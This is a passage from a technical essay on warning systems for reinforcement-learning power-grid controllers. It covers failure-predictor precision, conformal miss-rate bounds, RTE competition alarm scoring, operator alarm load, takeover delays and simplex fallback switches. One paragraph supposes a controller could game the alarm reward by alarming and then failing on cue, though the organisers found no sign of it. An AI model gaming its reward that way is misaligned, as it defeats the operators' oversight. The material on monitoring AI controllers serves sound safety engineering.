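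For a controller that fails once a year, precision is about 0.03%. With 288 steps a day, there would be about 37 false alarms daily.

The table shows how much these numbers depend on assumptions. Lehna and colleagues don't report the two error rates separately, so the second row uses the rates inferred earlier from their other scores. The third row shows the results if one safe step in ten is heavily loaded and the model never gives a false alarm on the rest. This allows for how they chose their safe examples, since ordinary steps may well be easier than heavily loaded ones.

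| Assumption | Precision, simulated runs | Precision, one failure a year | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% right on failures and on safe steps | 3% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 80% right on failures, 94% on safe steps | 6% | 0.06% | 17 |
| As the first row, with false alarms only on one safe step in ten | 24% | 0.3% | 4 |

The third row may overstate the model's performance, since the model saw few calm grids in training and its predictions for them could be wrong. All three rows also depend on the assumption that the model would detect a much better controller's failures as easily as the failures it was trained on, which nobody has tested.

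An operator would also merge consecutive alarm steps into one alarm. If a typical false alarm lasts half an hour, 37 alarm steps a day become about six alarms. This substantially reduces the control room's workload, but precision hardly improves, because the correct alarm steps before a failure also merge into one alarm. There would still be well over 2,000 false alarms for each real failure.

In the first row, a warning multiplies the odds of failure by 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7. This raises a risk of 0.005% to only 0.03%, well below the 0.2% at which responding was worthwhile in the cost example. For half of the warnings to be right, the predictor could give only about one false warning a year, or a false alarm on one step in roughly 24,000. A higher threshold would reduce false warnings but miss more failures. The published scores don't make clear how many more.

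### Bounding the share of failures missed

An operator may prefer to fix the miss rate first and then check how many false alarms result. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can fix the miss rate using only recorded failures, regardless of how the predictor works internally.

The engineer takes n recorded failures that played no part in training and sorts the predictor's scores for them from lowest to highest. To keep the miss rate at or below e, the engineer sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

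k = the whole part of e(n + 1)

and the alarm sounds at any score that reaches the threshold. If k is 0, the alarm has to be on all the time.

If the next failure is of the same sort as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It therefore falls below the k-th lowest recorded score with probability at most k / (n + 1), which is no more than e. For example, with 19 failures and a target of 10%, k is 2. If the two lowest scores are 0.12 and 0.31, the threshold is 0.31. The 19 recorded scores leave 20 gaps where the next score can land, and two of them lie below 0.31, so the next failure scores below the threshold with probability at most 2/20, or 10%.

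The rule also sets the minimum number of failures an operator needs. For a 1% bound, k reaches 1 only when n is at least 99. A 5% bound needs at least 19 failures, and a 0.1% bound needs at least 999. With 98 failures and a 1% bound, the only threshold that satisfies the rule keeps the alarm on constantly.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of this method on recorded driving data. A program forecast the movements of nearby traffic, and the alarm was meant to sound when another vehicle was about to come too close. With only 50 to 70 dangerous situations used to set the threshold, the miss rate stayed within the bound. On one of the two datasets, the false alarm rate was well below 1%. The second task was to predict whether a robot would fail to pick up an object. A target miss rate of 5% gave 5% misses and 11%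 false alarms, and a target of 10% gave 10% misses and 4% false alarms.

The threshold depends only on failures, so the bound doesn't change if failures are much rarer in operation than in the records. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by deleting safe examples. For a grid operator, this is a big advantage over the raw probabilities, which need to be corrected for the difference in failure rates.

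The bound holds on average over all the sets of failures that the engineer might have collected, so the miss rate for any one set can exceed it. With 99 failures and a 1% target, the threshold is the lowest score among those failures, and there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power 99) that the true miss rate at that threshold is above 1%. To be 95% sure that it isn't, the engineer would need 299 failures. An operator who will use one predictor for years should probably ask for this stronger guarantee.

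### False alarms, lead time and unfamiliar failures

The rule does not limit false alarms. When Luo and colleagues replaced their robot predictor's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the alarm sounded in 90% to 95% of safe cases. They also proved that for methods like theirs, which use only the ranking of the scores, the false alarm rate is at least 1 − (n + 1)e, where n is the number of failures and e is the target miss rate. With 49 failures and a 1% target, the alarm would have to sound at at least half of all safe moments, even with a perfect score.

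In Sandireddy's tests, tightening the target for missed fires from 5% to 1% raised the false alarm rate from 1.2–3.0% to 6.7–21.9%, depending on the detector and how it combined its detections. Some missed fires scored exactly zero, so the threshold had to fall almost to zero to catch enough of the hardest images. Grid failures that follow a sudden line loss may force the threshold down in the same way.

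The calibration has to account for lead time. If the engineer uses scores from one step before each failure, the bound covers warnings that may come only five minutes ahead, which is too late for most remedies. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*. They simulated a manoeuvre in which a pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other on an aircraft whose exact properties are unknown. A run failed if the sideways acceleration reached half that of gravity. They set the threshold using readings from a quarter of a second before the failure in each of 50 failed runs. Over ten such sets of runs, the share of failures with no alarm at least a quarter of a second ahead stayed below the bound. Scoring a forecast of the aircraft's state produced fewer false alarms than scoring the current readings.

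A quarter of a second is about as fast as a person can react, but the method works for any lead time. A grid engineer would use the scores from 25 minutes before each failure to set the threshold. At that point, LightGBM still gives many failures scores close to those of survivals, so the threshold would have to be low, which would cause more false alarms.

The bound also applies to failures overall, not to each kind of failure. With a 5% target, Sandireddy's detectors caught over 99% of the images with both fire and smoke, but only about 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone. This is a weakness in an early warning system because faint smoke often comes first. On the simulated grid, failures with greatly increased generation make up 1% of the total, so a predictor could miss all of them and still meet a 5% bound. The engineer can calculate a threshold for each known kind of failure and use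 the lowest. For a 5% bound, this requires at least 19 recorded failures of each kind, and it will again raise more false alarms. The engineer can't do this for a kind of failure that is missing from the records. For example, records made in Grid2Op would not include a runaway rise in voltage.

An engineer can instead bound the false alarm rate. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) does this by setting the threshold from successful runs. In the simplest version, the engineer records the highest score in each successful run and picks a threshold that few of these peaks exceed. The bound then applies to a whole run, which is more informative than a rate per step. Even at a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, 87% of safe weeks would contain at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. This method doesn't bound the miss rate. A single threshold can bound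 both rates only if the predictor separates failures from safe moments well enough.

Two later robot studies, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), change the threshold as the run goes on. This suits a robot task with a beginning and an end, and it would also suit a week-long scenario. But a real grid runs continuously, so there is no starting point from which to count steps.

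### Related failures and changing conditions

The proof requires the recorded failures and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Failures from the same run or the same week are too alike to count as separate evidence about other weeks. Luo and colleagues therefore used one trajectory from each driving scene. In the grid data, thirty runs share each scenario, so the same precaution would leave at most 1,662 of the 39,635 failures, which is still plenty for a 1% bound.

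The requirement matters most when conditions change. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) notes that an unexpected shift can make a miss almost certain, whatever the nominal bound. Engineers can respond by giving more weight to recorded failures that happened under conditions like the present ones. But according to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), this restores the guarantee only if they know, or can accurately estimate, how much more common those conditions have become.

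Another remedy is to adjust the threshold after each observed error. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the rule

new e = old e + λ(target − error)

For a failure alarm, e is the miss rate that the threshold currently allows, λ sets how fast e adjusts, and the error is 1 after a missed failure and 0 after a caught one. With a target of 5% and λ = 0.02, a miss cuts the allowed rate from 5% to 3.1%, and each catch adds 0.1 percentage points. Returning to 5% therefore takes 19 catches, or 19 years for a controller that fails once a year. The rule also guarantees only the long-run average, so it permits a run of misses if later caution makes up for them. Staff interventions also hide some of the outcomes needed to update e.

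*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) tested a fixed and an adaptive threshold on simulated grids. The thresholds determined which possible line losses needed a full calculation and which a quick approximation could clear. The aim was that at most 15% of the losses skipped would cause an overload. When the grids were under more stress than in the calibration data, that share was 50% to 86% with the fixed threshold on two of the three grids. On the largest grid, which has 1,354 nodes, the adaptive threshold could not reduce it below about 50%. The approximation predicted no overload for almost all of the line losses that caused one, an error that no threshold can correct.

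Manoharan's method sets the threshold at each operating point by running the full calculation on a random sample of line losses. On all three grids, the overload rate among the losses it skipped stayed within the limit, and the method avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations. If the sample contains no overloads, 22 checks are enough to support a 10% limit with 90% confidence, and 45 are enough for a 5% limit.

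An operator could check a failure predictor in the same way, by picking random moments when the alarm was silent and simulating what the controller would have done next. But the limits would have to be far stricter. To show with 90% confidence that a failure follows fewer than 1 in 10,000 silent moments, the operator would need about 23,000 simulations with no failures. Even 1 in 10,000 is about twice the base rate of a controller that fails once a year.

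### The figures to report

Three figures tell an operator much more about a predictor than its accuracy does. The table shows what the published results for LightGBM allow.

| Measure | What to state with it | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate at a stated lead time | The number of failures tested | About 20% over 5, 15 and 25 minutes together, with no figure for 25 minutes alone |
| False alarms per day | The rule for merging alarms, and whether the test used complete scenarios | 17 to 37 before merging, if ordinary steps are as hard as the selected ones |
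| Precision at the real base rate | The base rate and its source | 3% to 6% in the simulated runs, 0.03% to 0.06% at one failure a year |

The number of failures in the test matters because a predictor can look better than it is when tested on only a few. One that catches 20 failures out of 20 could still miss up to 14% of failures in general, at 95% confidence. The base rate matters because the same predictor can do well in a simulator with frequent blackouts but give mostly false alarms on a grid that almost never has one.

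All three figures should come from the same threshold. Otherwise, a developer could quote the miss rate at a low threshold and the false alarms at a high one. It is better still to report the figures for a range of thresholds and let the operator choose one. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* does something similar by plotting accuracy against the average time of detection.

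## Warning a human operator in time to act

A failure predictor can meet its target for missed failures and still be of little use in a control room if its warnings come too late or too often. RTE included both problems in its 2021 competition, in which a controller had to run a simulated grid and send an alarm before it failed. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules and results. RTE added the alarm task because the earlier winners were far from perfect. Marot (2022) writes in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* that nobody would deploy them unsupervised, but that operators might accept an imperfect assistant that warned them when it was likely to fail.

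### The attention budget

The competition used the grid of 36 substations. An opponent program attacked one of ten lines about once a day and kept it out of service for two to eight hours. The final test had 24 week-long scenarios. The cost of running the grid, including blackouts, made up 70% of the score, and the alarms made up 30%.

A controller could have scored well on alarms by sending them constantly, so the organisers gave it an attention budget to represent the operator's limited patience. Each alarm uses 1 unit. The budget refills at 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3, and a controller with less than 1 unit left can't send an alarm. Three alarms in quick succession empty a full budget, and the controller must then wait 16 hours before sending another.

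This limit is strict enough that the LightGBM predictor discussed earlier, even with its false alarms merged, would have no alarm budget left for most of the week.

The budget is also a crude model of a human operator. Marot and colleagues argue that relevant warnings improve an operator's relationship with an assistant and irrelevant ones harm it. In the competition, however, every warning uses 1 unit of the budget, relevant or not, and the budget refills at the same rate afterward.

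### How the organisers scored an alarm

An alarm counts if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and the ideal is 35 minutes. The organisers reasoned that an operator can't study the problem properly in the last ten minutes, and that an alarm more than an hour ahead isn't specific enough. The controller also has to identify which of three areas of the grid is in trouble.

Completing a scenario earns 100 points on the alarm score, and a blackout without a valid alarm costs 200. For a blackout with a valid alarm, the published formula is

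score = 100 × (1 − |35 − lead time| / 25) × F

where the lead time is in minutes and F is 1 if the alarm names the right area and 0.67 if it doesn't.

In one December scenario, the winning controller sent an alarm 45 minutes before the blackout. That is 10 minutes from the ideal, so the formula gives 100 × (1 − 10/25) = 60 points, or 40 if the area was wrong. The results table gives 56, which this formula can't produce with either value of F. The preprint, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), prints the same formula and the same table. The scores in the table fit a squared version instead:

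score = 100 × (1 − ((35 − lead time) / 25)²) × F

The December alarm then earns 84 points for timing, and two-thirds of that is 56. All nine valid alarms in the table fit this version, with F equal to 1 or 2/3. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* shows that the simulator's version of the alarm score for training controllers also squares the distance, although it halves the score for a wrong area. The organisers almost certainly used the squared version. It reduces the penalty for imperfect timing, so an alarm 15 minutes from the ideal earns 64% of the points instead of 40%.

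Both formulas give zero at exactly 10 or 60 minutes, and the training code treats a zero as no valid alarm. Because the simulator advances in five-minute steps, an alarm has to come 15 to 55 minutes ahead to count.

A perfect alarm followed by a blackout earns 100 points, the same as no blackout. A controller could therefore, in principle, learn to send an alarm and then fail at the predicted time, though the blackout would lower its operating score. Marot and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the two best controllers and found no sign of it.

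### Nine valid alarms in sixteen failures

The winner, Xd_silly, and the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, each completed 16 of the 24 scenarios. Both failed the same seven scenarios, and each failed one more that the other completed. The table shows the lead time and score of each controller's best alarm in these nine scenarios.

| Scenario | Xd_silly, minutes ahead | Score | SupremaciaChina, minutes ahead | Score |
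|---|---|---|---|---|
| December, 1 | 10 | −200 | 10 | −200 |
| December, 2 | 45 | 56 | 40 | 64 |
| February | 10 | −200 | 15 | 24 |
| January, 1 | 20 | 42.7 | 75 | −200 |
| January, 2 | 35 | 66.7 | 45 | 56 |
| June | 35 | 100 | completed | – |
| March | completed | – | 10 | −200 |
| November, 1 | 40 | 64 | 10 | −200 |
| November, 2 | 10 | −200 | 20 | 42.7 |

Xd_silly gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failures and SupremaciaChina in four. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for Xd_silly's rate runs from about 24% to 91%, so the test can't show which controller gives better warnings.

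The miss rate also depends heavily on the ten-minute rule. In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the controller sent an alarm exactly ten minutes before the blackout. Under the illustrative time budget given earlier, an operator might have been able to use some of those warnings if switching could still save the grid. But one of the "valid" alarms came only 15 minutes ahead, too late for redispatch.

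Judging by the scores, only one of the nine alarms, the June one, named the right area, while random guesses among three areas would get about three right. RTE's training code also gives no bonus to an alarm that names several areas, so some of the other eight may have been vague rather than wrong. Either way, the operator would have had to locate the trouble, and diagnosis is one of the longer stages in the time budget.

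Marot and colleagues don't report how many alarms were false, but the number can be estimated from their averages. Xd_silly sent 0.63 alarms a day over about 132 simulated days, or roughly 83 alarms. If each of the five failures it warned of had one valid alarm, about one alarm in 17 was valid. For SupremaciaChina, which sent 0.78 alarms a day, it was about one in 26. Many of the other alarms probably came at moments of real danger from which the controller then recovered, but an operator who responded to one of these would have found the problem already solved.

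Xd_silly sends an alarm only if it finds no sequence of actions that clears an overload. It uses a neural network to predict how actions will affect the lines, searches for sequences of up to four actions, and checks the best ones in simulation. SupremaciaChina mostly follows rules that check for overloads and missing lines, and it adds a learned model that estimates how appropriate an alarm would be. It reacts to almost any overload, so 10% of the time it had less than 1 unit of budget left and could not send an alarm, compared with 1.5% of the time for Xd_silly.

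In the first January scenario, SupremaciaChina used the last of its alarm budget 75 minutes before its blackout, too early for the alarm to count, and then made a long series of topology changes that didn't save the grid. Xd_silly got through the same evening with four actions. It failed much later, 95 minutes before the end of the week, and still had enough budget for an alarm 20 minutes beforehand.

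In the second December and second January scenarios, both controllers' last alarms were well timed partly because the controllers had run out of alarm budget. Marot and colleagues think the controllers would probably have sent another alarm if they'd had more budget left. The good timing in those two scenarios is therefore weak evidence that the controllers could predict failure.

### Why a better controller can be harder to predict

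Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules in a small experiment. They attached the same rules to two controllers, one that does nothing and one "expert" that simulates actions before choosing one. Each controller ran 24 one-month scenarios and completed none of them.

The basic rule sends an alarm when a line is out of service and another is overloaded. It gave valid alarms in 14 of the 24 scenarios for the do-nothing controller and in 10 for the expert. The researchers then added look-ahead. At each step, the program simulates losing each line the opponent could attack and sends an alarm if the resulting overload would exceed a threshold and no alarm has gone out recently.

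| Alarm rule | Do-nothing controller | Expert controller |
|---|---|---|
| Line out and overload present | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, with look-ahead | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Look-ahead cut the missed failures from 10 to 3 for the do-nothing controller, but only from 14 to 11 for the expert. Marot and colleagues suggest that this is because the do-nothing controller fails for simple reasons. When one line is missing and another is overloaded, a blackout is nearly certain if nobody acts. The expert clears many such overloads, and its remaining failures have more complicated causes.

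A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a grid with a do-nothing controller would black out on 100 evenings, 80 of them after a slow overload and 20 after a sudden event. A predictor that catches 90% of the slow failures and 20% of the sudden ones would catch 76 of the 100. A better controller then learns to prevent 70 of the slow failures. Of the 30 failures left, 10 are slow and 20 are sudden, and the same predictor catches 13, or 43%, because most of the failures that were easy to predict no longer happen. The operator is still better off, because the number of failures without a warning has fallen from 24 to 17.

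Another possible explanation for the result, which Marot and colleagues also mention, is that the expert's alarms were wasted. The rules don't take the controller's own actions into account, so they send alarms for overloads that the expert is about to clear, and these use up the budget. Rerunning the experiment without a budget would show how much of the gap this explains. If most of the gap remained, the expert's failures would really be harder to foresee with such rules. Otherwise, a simulation that includes the controller's response might be enough to fix the problem.

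The sample is small and the expert is not very good, since it failed every month. Still, the result suggests that a miss rate measured on a weak controller, such as LightGBM's estimated 20%, may not apply to a strong one.

### From alarms to alerts

The opponent's random attacks made the 2021 task partly impossible. If an attack causes a blackout within minutes, no controller can send an alarm 35 minutes ahead except by luck. The 2023 version of the competition set a more feasible task, in which the controller sends an "alert" for a particular line if it predicts that losing that line would cause it to fail. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), by Artelys, a French company that entered, describes the alerts as covering line losses in the next hour that the controller may not be able to handle.

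The score examines an alert only when the opponent attacks a line. If the controller then survives the next 12 steps, or one hour, silence was right. If it fails within the hour, an alert was right. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives these default rewards for training:

| | Blackout within an hour of the attack | No blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sent before the attack | +2 | −1 |
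| No alert | −10 | +1 |

These numbers imply a threshold. If p is the probability that the controller fails after losing the line, an alert earns 2p − (1 − p) on average, and silence earns −10p + (1 − p). The alert is better when

3p − 1 > 1 − 11p

which means when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. A well-trained controller would thus send an alert even though it expected to survive six times out of seven.

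This is the conditional prediction recommended earlier for failures with no build-up, and it lets the operator prepare for a specific line loss.

The drawback is that the score no longer limits how many alerts an operator sees. The training reward doesn't account for the operator's limited attention, and it penalizes a needless alert only if the opponent attacks that line. If ten lines are each above the 14% threshold, the best policy under this reward is to send all ten alerts and repeat them at every step until the lines fall below it.

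Alerts counted for 25% of the overall score, according to the scoring code from RTE (2023). On the leaderboard that Artelys published, Artelys scored 61.13 on alerts and the next two teams scored 48.97 and 46.55. The second-place team did slightly better on operating cost and much better on the use of renewable energy, and lost only because of its alerts. Van der Sar and colleagues name a different 2023 winner, with Artelys second, so the two accounts may refer to different rounds. Neither account includes the number of failures with and without an alert, and a miss rate can't be calculated from an average score of 61.

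### How many alarms an operator can handle

In both competitions, a controller's score depends on when it sends a warning, but no human operator receives the warning. The organisers in effect assume that an operator who gets a valid alarm will act on it and prevent the failure. If operators respond to 80% of valid alarms and succeed in 60% of those cases, a predictor that warns of 63% of failures prevents 0.63 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 30%, of them. The 80% and 60% are invented, and neither competition provides better estimates.

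The main industry guidance on how many alarms one person can handle is in EEMUA 191 (from a British association of industrial equipment users), the American standard ISA-18.2, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. These documents were written mainly for process plants such as refineries, but the limits concern the person rather than the plant. All three treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes (roughly 150 a day) as very likely to be acceptable, and about two every ten minutes (300 a day) as the most that is manageable. The two standards also define an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and recommend that fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods exceed that level.

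The competition's 1.5 alarms a day is about 1% of the acceptable load, and the 37 false alarms a day estimated earlier for LightGBM would be a quarter of it. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that a predictor meets the standards even though nearly all its warnings are false. But the limits cover every alarm the operator receives, and a grid control room already receives many.

Meeting ISA-18.2's definition of an alarm is harder than keeping the alarm rate acceptable. The standard defines an alarm as a signal of a condition that requires a timely response. A message that the controller has a 2% chance of failing in the next hour doesn't qualify unless someone has decided what the operator should do about it. If no useful action has been identified, it would be better to display the estimate on a screen than to sound an alarm.

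An average alarm rate also doesn't show how quickly alarms arrive at the worst moments. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the two operators received 275 alarms, or about one every two and a half seconds, according to the UK Health and Safety Executive's 1997 report. Overloaded lines may set off a similar flood of alarms when a grid is close to a blackout, and a predictor's warning is useful mainly if it comes before the flood starts.

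### What false alarms do to the response

Laboratory experiments suggest that people respond less often to alarms that are less often right. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. If operators did the same with Xd_silly, they would respond to one alarm in 17, and since they couldn't tell which alarms were valid, they would miss nearly all the valid ones. This extrapolates well below 25%, the lowest rate tested, and a trained operator responsible for a national grid has more at stake than a student.

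*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, a review by Wickens and Dixon (2007), pooled 35 results from 20 studies. When an automated diagnosis was right less than about 70% of the time, people tended to perform worse with it than with no aid. This figure comes mostly from experiments in which faults were common, so it doesn't transfer easily to rare failures, although people often quote it as a minimum for any warning system.

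The best evidence from real control rooms is more encouraging. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of aircraft getting too close. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

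That last finding probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory. An air traffic controller can see on the screen within seconds whether two aircraft are converging, so a false alert does little harm and a true one is easy to confirm. A grid operator who learns that an RL controller may fail in 35 minutes has no equally quick check, particularly if no line is overloaded yet. Precision also differed, at about 50% in the air traffic data and around 6% for the 2021 winner. I expect a grid operator's response to fall between the two cases, and closer to the air traffic result if the warning shows the simulated line loss it is based on.

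### Taking over after a long period of watching

An operator who believes the warning still has to take over a grid that the RL controller has been running. By then the controller may have split five or six substations, and the operator has to understand that layout before changing it.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer over their first decisions after the failure than people who had been deciding for themselves. The loss was smaller for people who had kept some part in the decisions. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found across 18 experiments that more automation improved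 routine performance and reduced workload, but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. This was clearest once the automation went beyond supplying information and began choosing actions.

Even experienced operators can rely too much on automated warnings. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulator, with a program that pointed out upcoming conflicts between aircraft. The program helped while it was reliable, but when it missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the program. Similarly, an operator who relies on a failure predictor may watch the grid less closely, and the failures it misses would then be more dangerous than they would be without the predictor.

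Most measurements of takeover time come from driving. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control from an automated car with no emergency and no time limit. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. These times don't apply to a power grid, where a takeover takes minutes, but the thirteenfold range is relevant. An engineer who bases the required lead time on an average operator's response will leave too little time for slower operators, or for an average operator at four in the morning. In the illustrative budget, a lead time of 20 minutes, which two of the nine valid alarms in 2021 had, leaves 3.5 minutes to spare for redispatch. An operator who needs seven minutes for the diagnosis instead of three more than uses up that margin.

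A control room can reduce this delay by keeping the operator involved. It could, for instance, have the operator approve some of the controller's actions each hour, or return the grid to its standard topology whenever conditions are calm, so that the operator has less to learn when taking over. Both measures would lower performance or add work, and neither competition tested them.

### AINETUS and the trial that is still missing

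AINETUS, the open-source software that grew out of AI4REALNET, is the platform most likely to give such warnings to grid operators. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that it is now available worldwide through LF Energy. The software is based on two uses in transmission grids. The first is finding and relieving congestion, and the second is moving the assistant from simulation to real operation, which includes alerting the operator when limited data prevent it from running the grid by itself.

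The operator's screen, InteractiveAI, shows the state of the grid, risk notifications, and suggested actions, according to Bessa's slides from February 2026. This addresses some of the problems above, because a warning with a possible remedy is closer to the ISA-18.2 definition of an alarm.

AI4REALNET has fairly detailed plans for testing with people. By September 2025, it had drawn up 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios for its three sectors, along with procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust through InteractiveAI, according to the project's report on CORDIS. The report gives no results from operators. The most recent public account is the programme of an industry meeting in Berlin, where LF Energy (2026) scheduled a ten-minute talk on AINETUS for 15 September. The talk's summary lists the screens, the RL controllers and the tools for explanation and uncertainty,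 but no trial. The AINETUS page still describes the public roadmap as under development.

AI tools can reach grid control rooms. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* (Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster) cites GridOptions, a decision-support tool in use at the transmission operator TenneT. Its use shows that operators will work with this kind of software, but not whether they can keep a grid running when an RL controller fails.

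Researchers could test this directly by putting operators in a simulator, letting an RL controller bring the grid into a dangerous state, and comparing how often blackouts follow with and without the predictor's warnings. If the warnings cut the share of dangerous runs that end in a blackout from 50% to 25%, the researchers would need about 55 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large transmission company with a training simulator could feasibly do this.

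False alarms are harder to reproduce. At Xd_silly's rate of about 16 false alarms for each valid one, 55 valid warnings would come with some 880 false ones, spread over more than four years of simulated operation. A short trial has to leave most of these out, so its operators will see warnings that are usually right and will probably respond faster than they would after a year of false alarms.

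## Handing control to a backup automatically

In the Iberian blackout, 22 seconds passed between the disconnection in Granada and the loss of synchronism with the rest of Europe. No operator can diagnose a problem and choose a remedy in that time. When a failure develops that fast, a program has to transfer control from the RL controller to a fallback controller without anyone checking the decision first.

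Some fighter aircraft already carry a backup program that takes control automatically. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed three times for him to recover. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system is designed to start this manoeuvre when the predicted recovery path, with a safety margin, would meet the terrain.

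### The simplex architecture

The standard design for such systems is the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It combines a complex controller that performs well but cannot be fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. According to Crenshaw's 2008 doctoral thesis, this combination keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

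*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a short verified one checks the result. If the result is out of order or the fast program takes too long, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

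A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. But the switch only has to determine whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the command. If so, the switch lets the complex controller's command through. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the much older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

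The switch therefore requires the recoverable set, which is every state from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits from then on. This set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything, but no driver can stop it in time.

### A correct alarm that comes one step too late

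Suppose a tank overflows if its level goes above 300 cm. Water drains from it steadily, and a slow valve sets the inflow. Once a minute, a controller can adjust the rate at which the level rises, increasing or decreasing that rate by up to 2 cm per minute. The backup always decreases it by 2 cm per minute.

If the level is rising by 10 cm per minute when the backup takes over, it rises by 8 cm in the next minute, then by 6, 4 and 2, and then stops. That adds up to 20 cm, so at this rate the tank is recoverable only up to 280 cm. For any even rate r, the backup needs r(r − 2)/4 cm of free space.

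| Rate of rise (cm per minute) | Space the backup needs | Highest recoverable level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 cm | 294 cm |
| 10 | 20 cm | 280 cm |
| 14 | 42 cm | 258 cm |
| 20 | 90 cm | 210 cm |

Now suppose the RL controller makes a mistake and keeps the level rising by 10 cm per minute.

| Minute | Level | Peak if the backup takes over now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 cm | 280 cm |
| 1 | 270 cm | 290 cm |
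| 2 | 280 cm | 300 cm |
| 3 | 290 cm | 310 cm, overflow |

A predictor that raises the alarm at minute 3 is correct, since the tank has 10 cm of free space and will overflow within two minutes if the RL controller stays in charge. But the backup can no longer prevent the overflow, because even with it in control the level reaches 298 cm after one minute and 304 cm after two.

A simplex switch avoids this by testing each action before the plant carries it out. At 270 cm, holding the rate at 10 would raise the level to 280 cm, which is still recoverable, so the switch allows it. Raising the rate to 12 would bring the level to 282 cm, leaving 18 cm of space when 30 cm is needed. The switch therefore rejects that action and the backup takes over, even though the level is still 30 cm below the brim.

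A simpler switch ignores the proposed action and leaves a margin for the worst that any action could do in one step. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this technique as common. In the tank, this switch would hand control to the backup at any level above 258 cm when the rate is 10. It needs less information but interrupts the RL controller more often.

### What a proven switch guarantees

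A short proof shows that the tank never overflows. The tank starts in a recoverable state, and the switch allows an action only if the next state is also recoverable. Otherwise the backup acts, and by definition it keeps the state recoverable. The tank therefore never leaves the recoverable set.

The proof makes no assumptions about the RL controller, so even random outputs from it would not cause an overflow. Engineers can also retrain the controller without repeating the proof, an advantage that Hobbs and colleagues emphasise.

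The guarantee holds only if the plant behaves as the model assumes. If the drain might slow enough to add 1 cm per minute, the backup needs 25 cm instead of 20 at a rate of 10 cm per minute, and the highest recoverable level falls to 275 cm. An engineer can allow for this when calculating the set of recoverable states. But if a blockage then adds 5 cm per minute, the backup would need 49 cm for a tank handed over at 275 cm, and the tank would overflow despite the proof. A level sensor stuck at 200 cm would also keep the switch from detecting a dangerous level. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switch, and that the simple controller must run on time.

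A switch triggered by a learned predictor has no comparable guarantee. Suppose the RL controller would fail ten times a year on its own and the predictor misses 20% of failures. Two failures a year would still happen, even if the backup prevented all the others. If a software update makes the controller fail 100 times a year, at least 20 would happen at the same miss rate, and the miss rate may well rise because the new failures look different. A proven switch would prevent all the failures in either case, provided the plant behaves as the model allows.

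### When the recoverable set is out of reach

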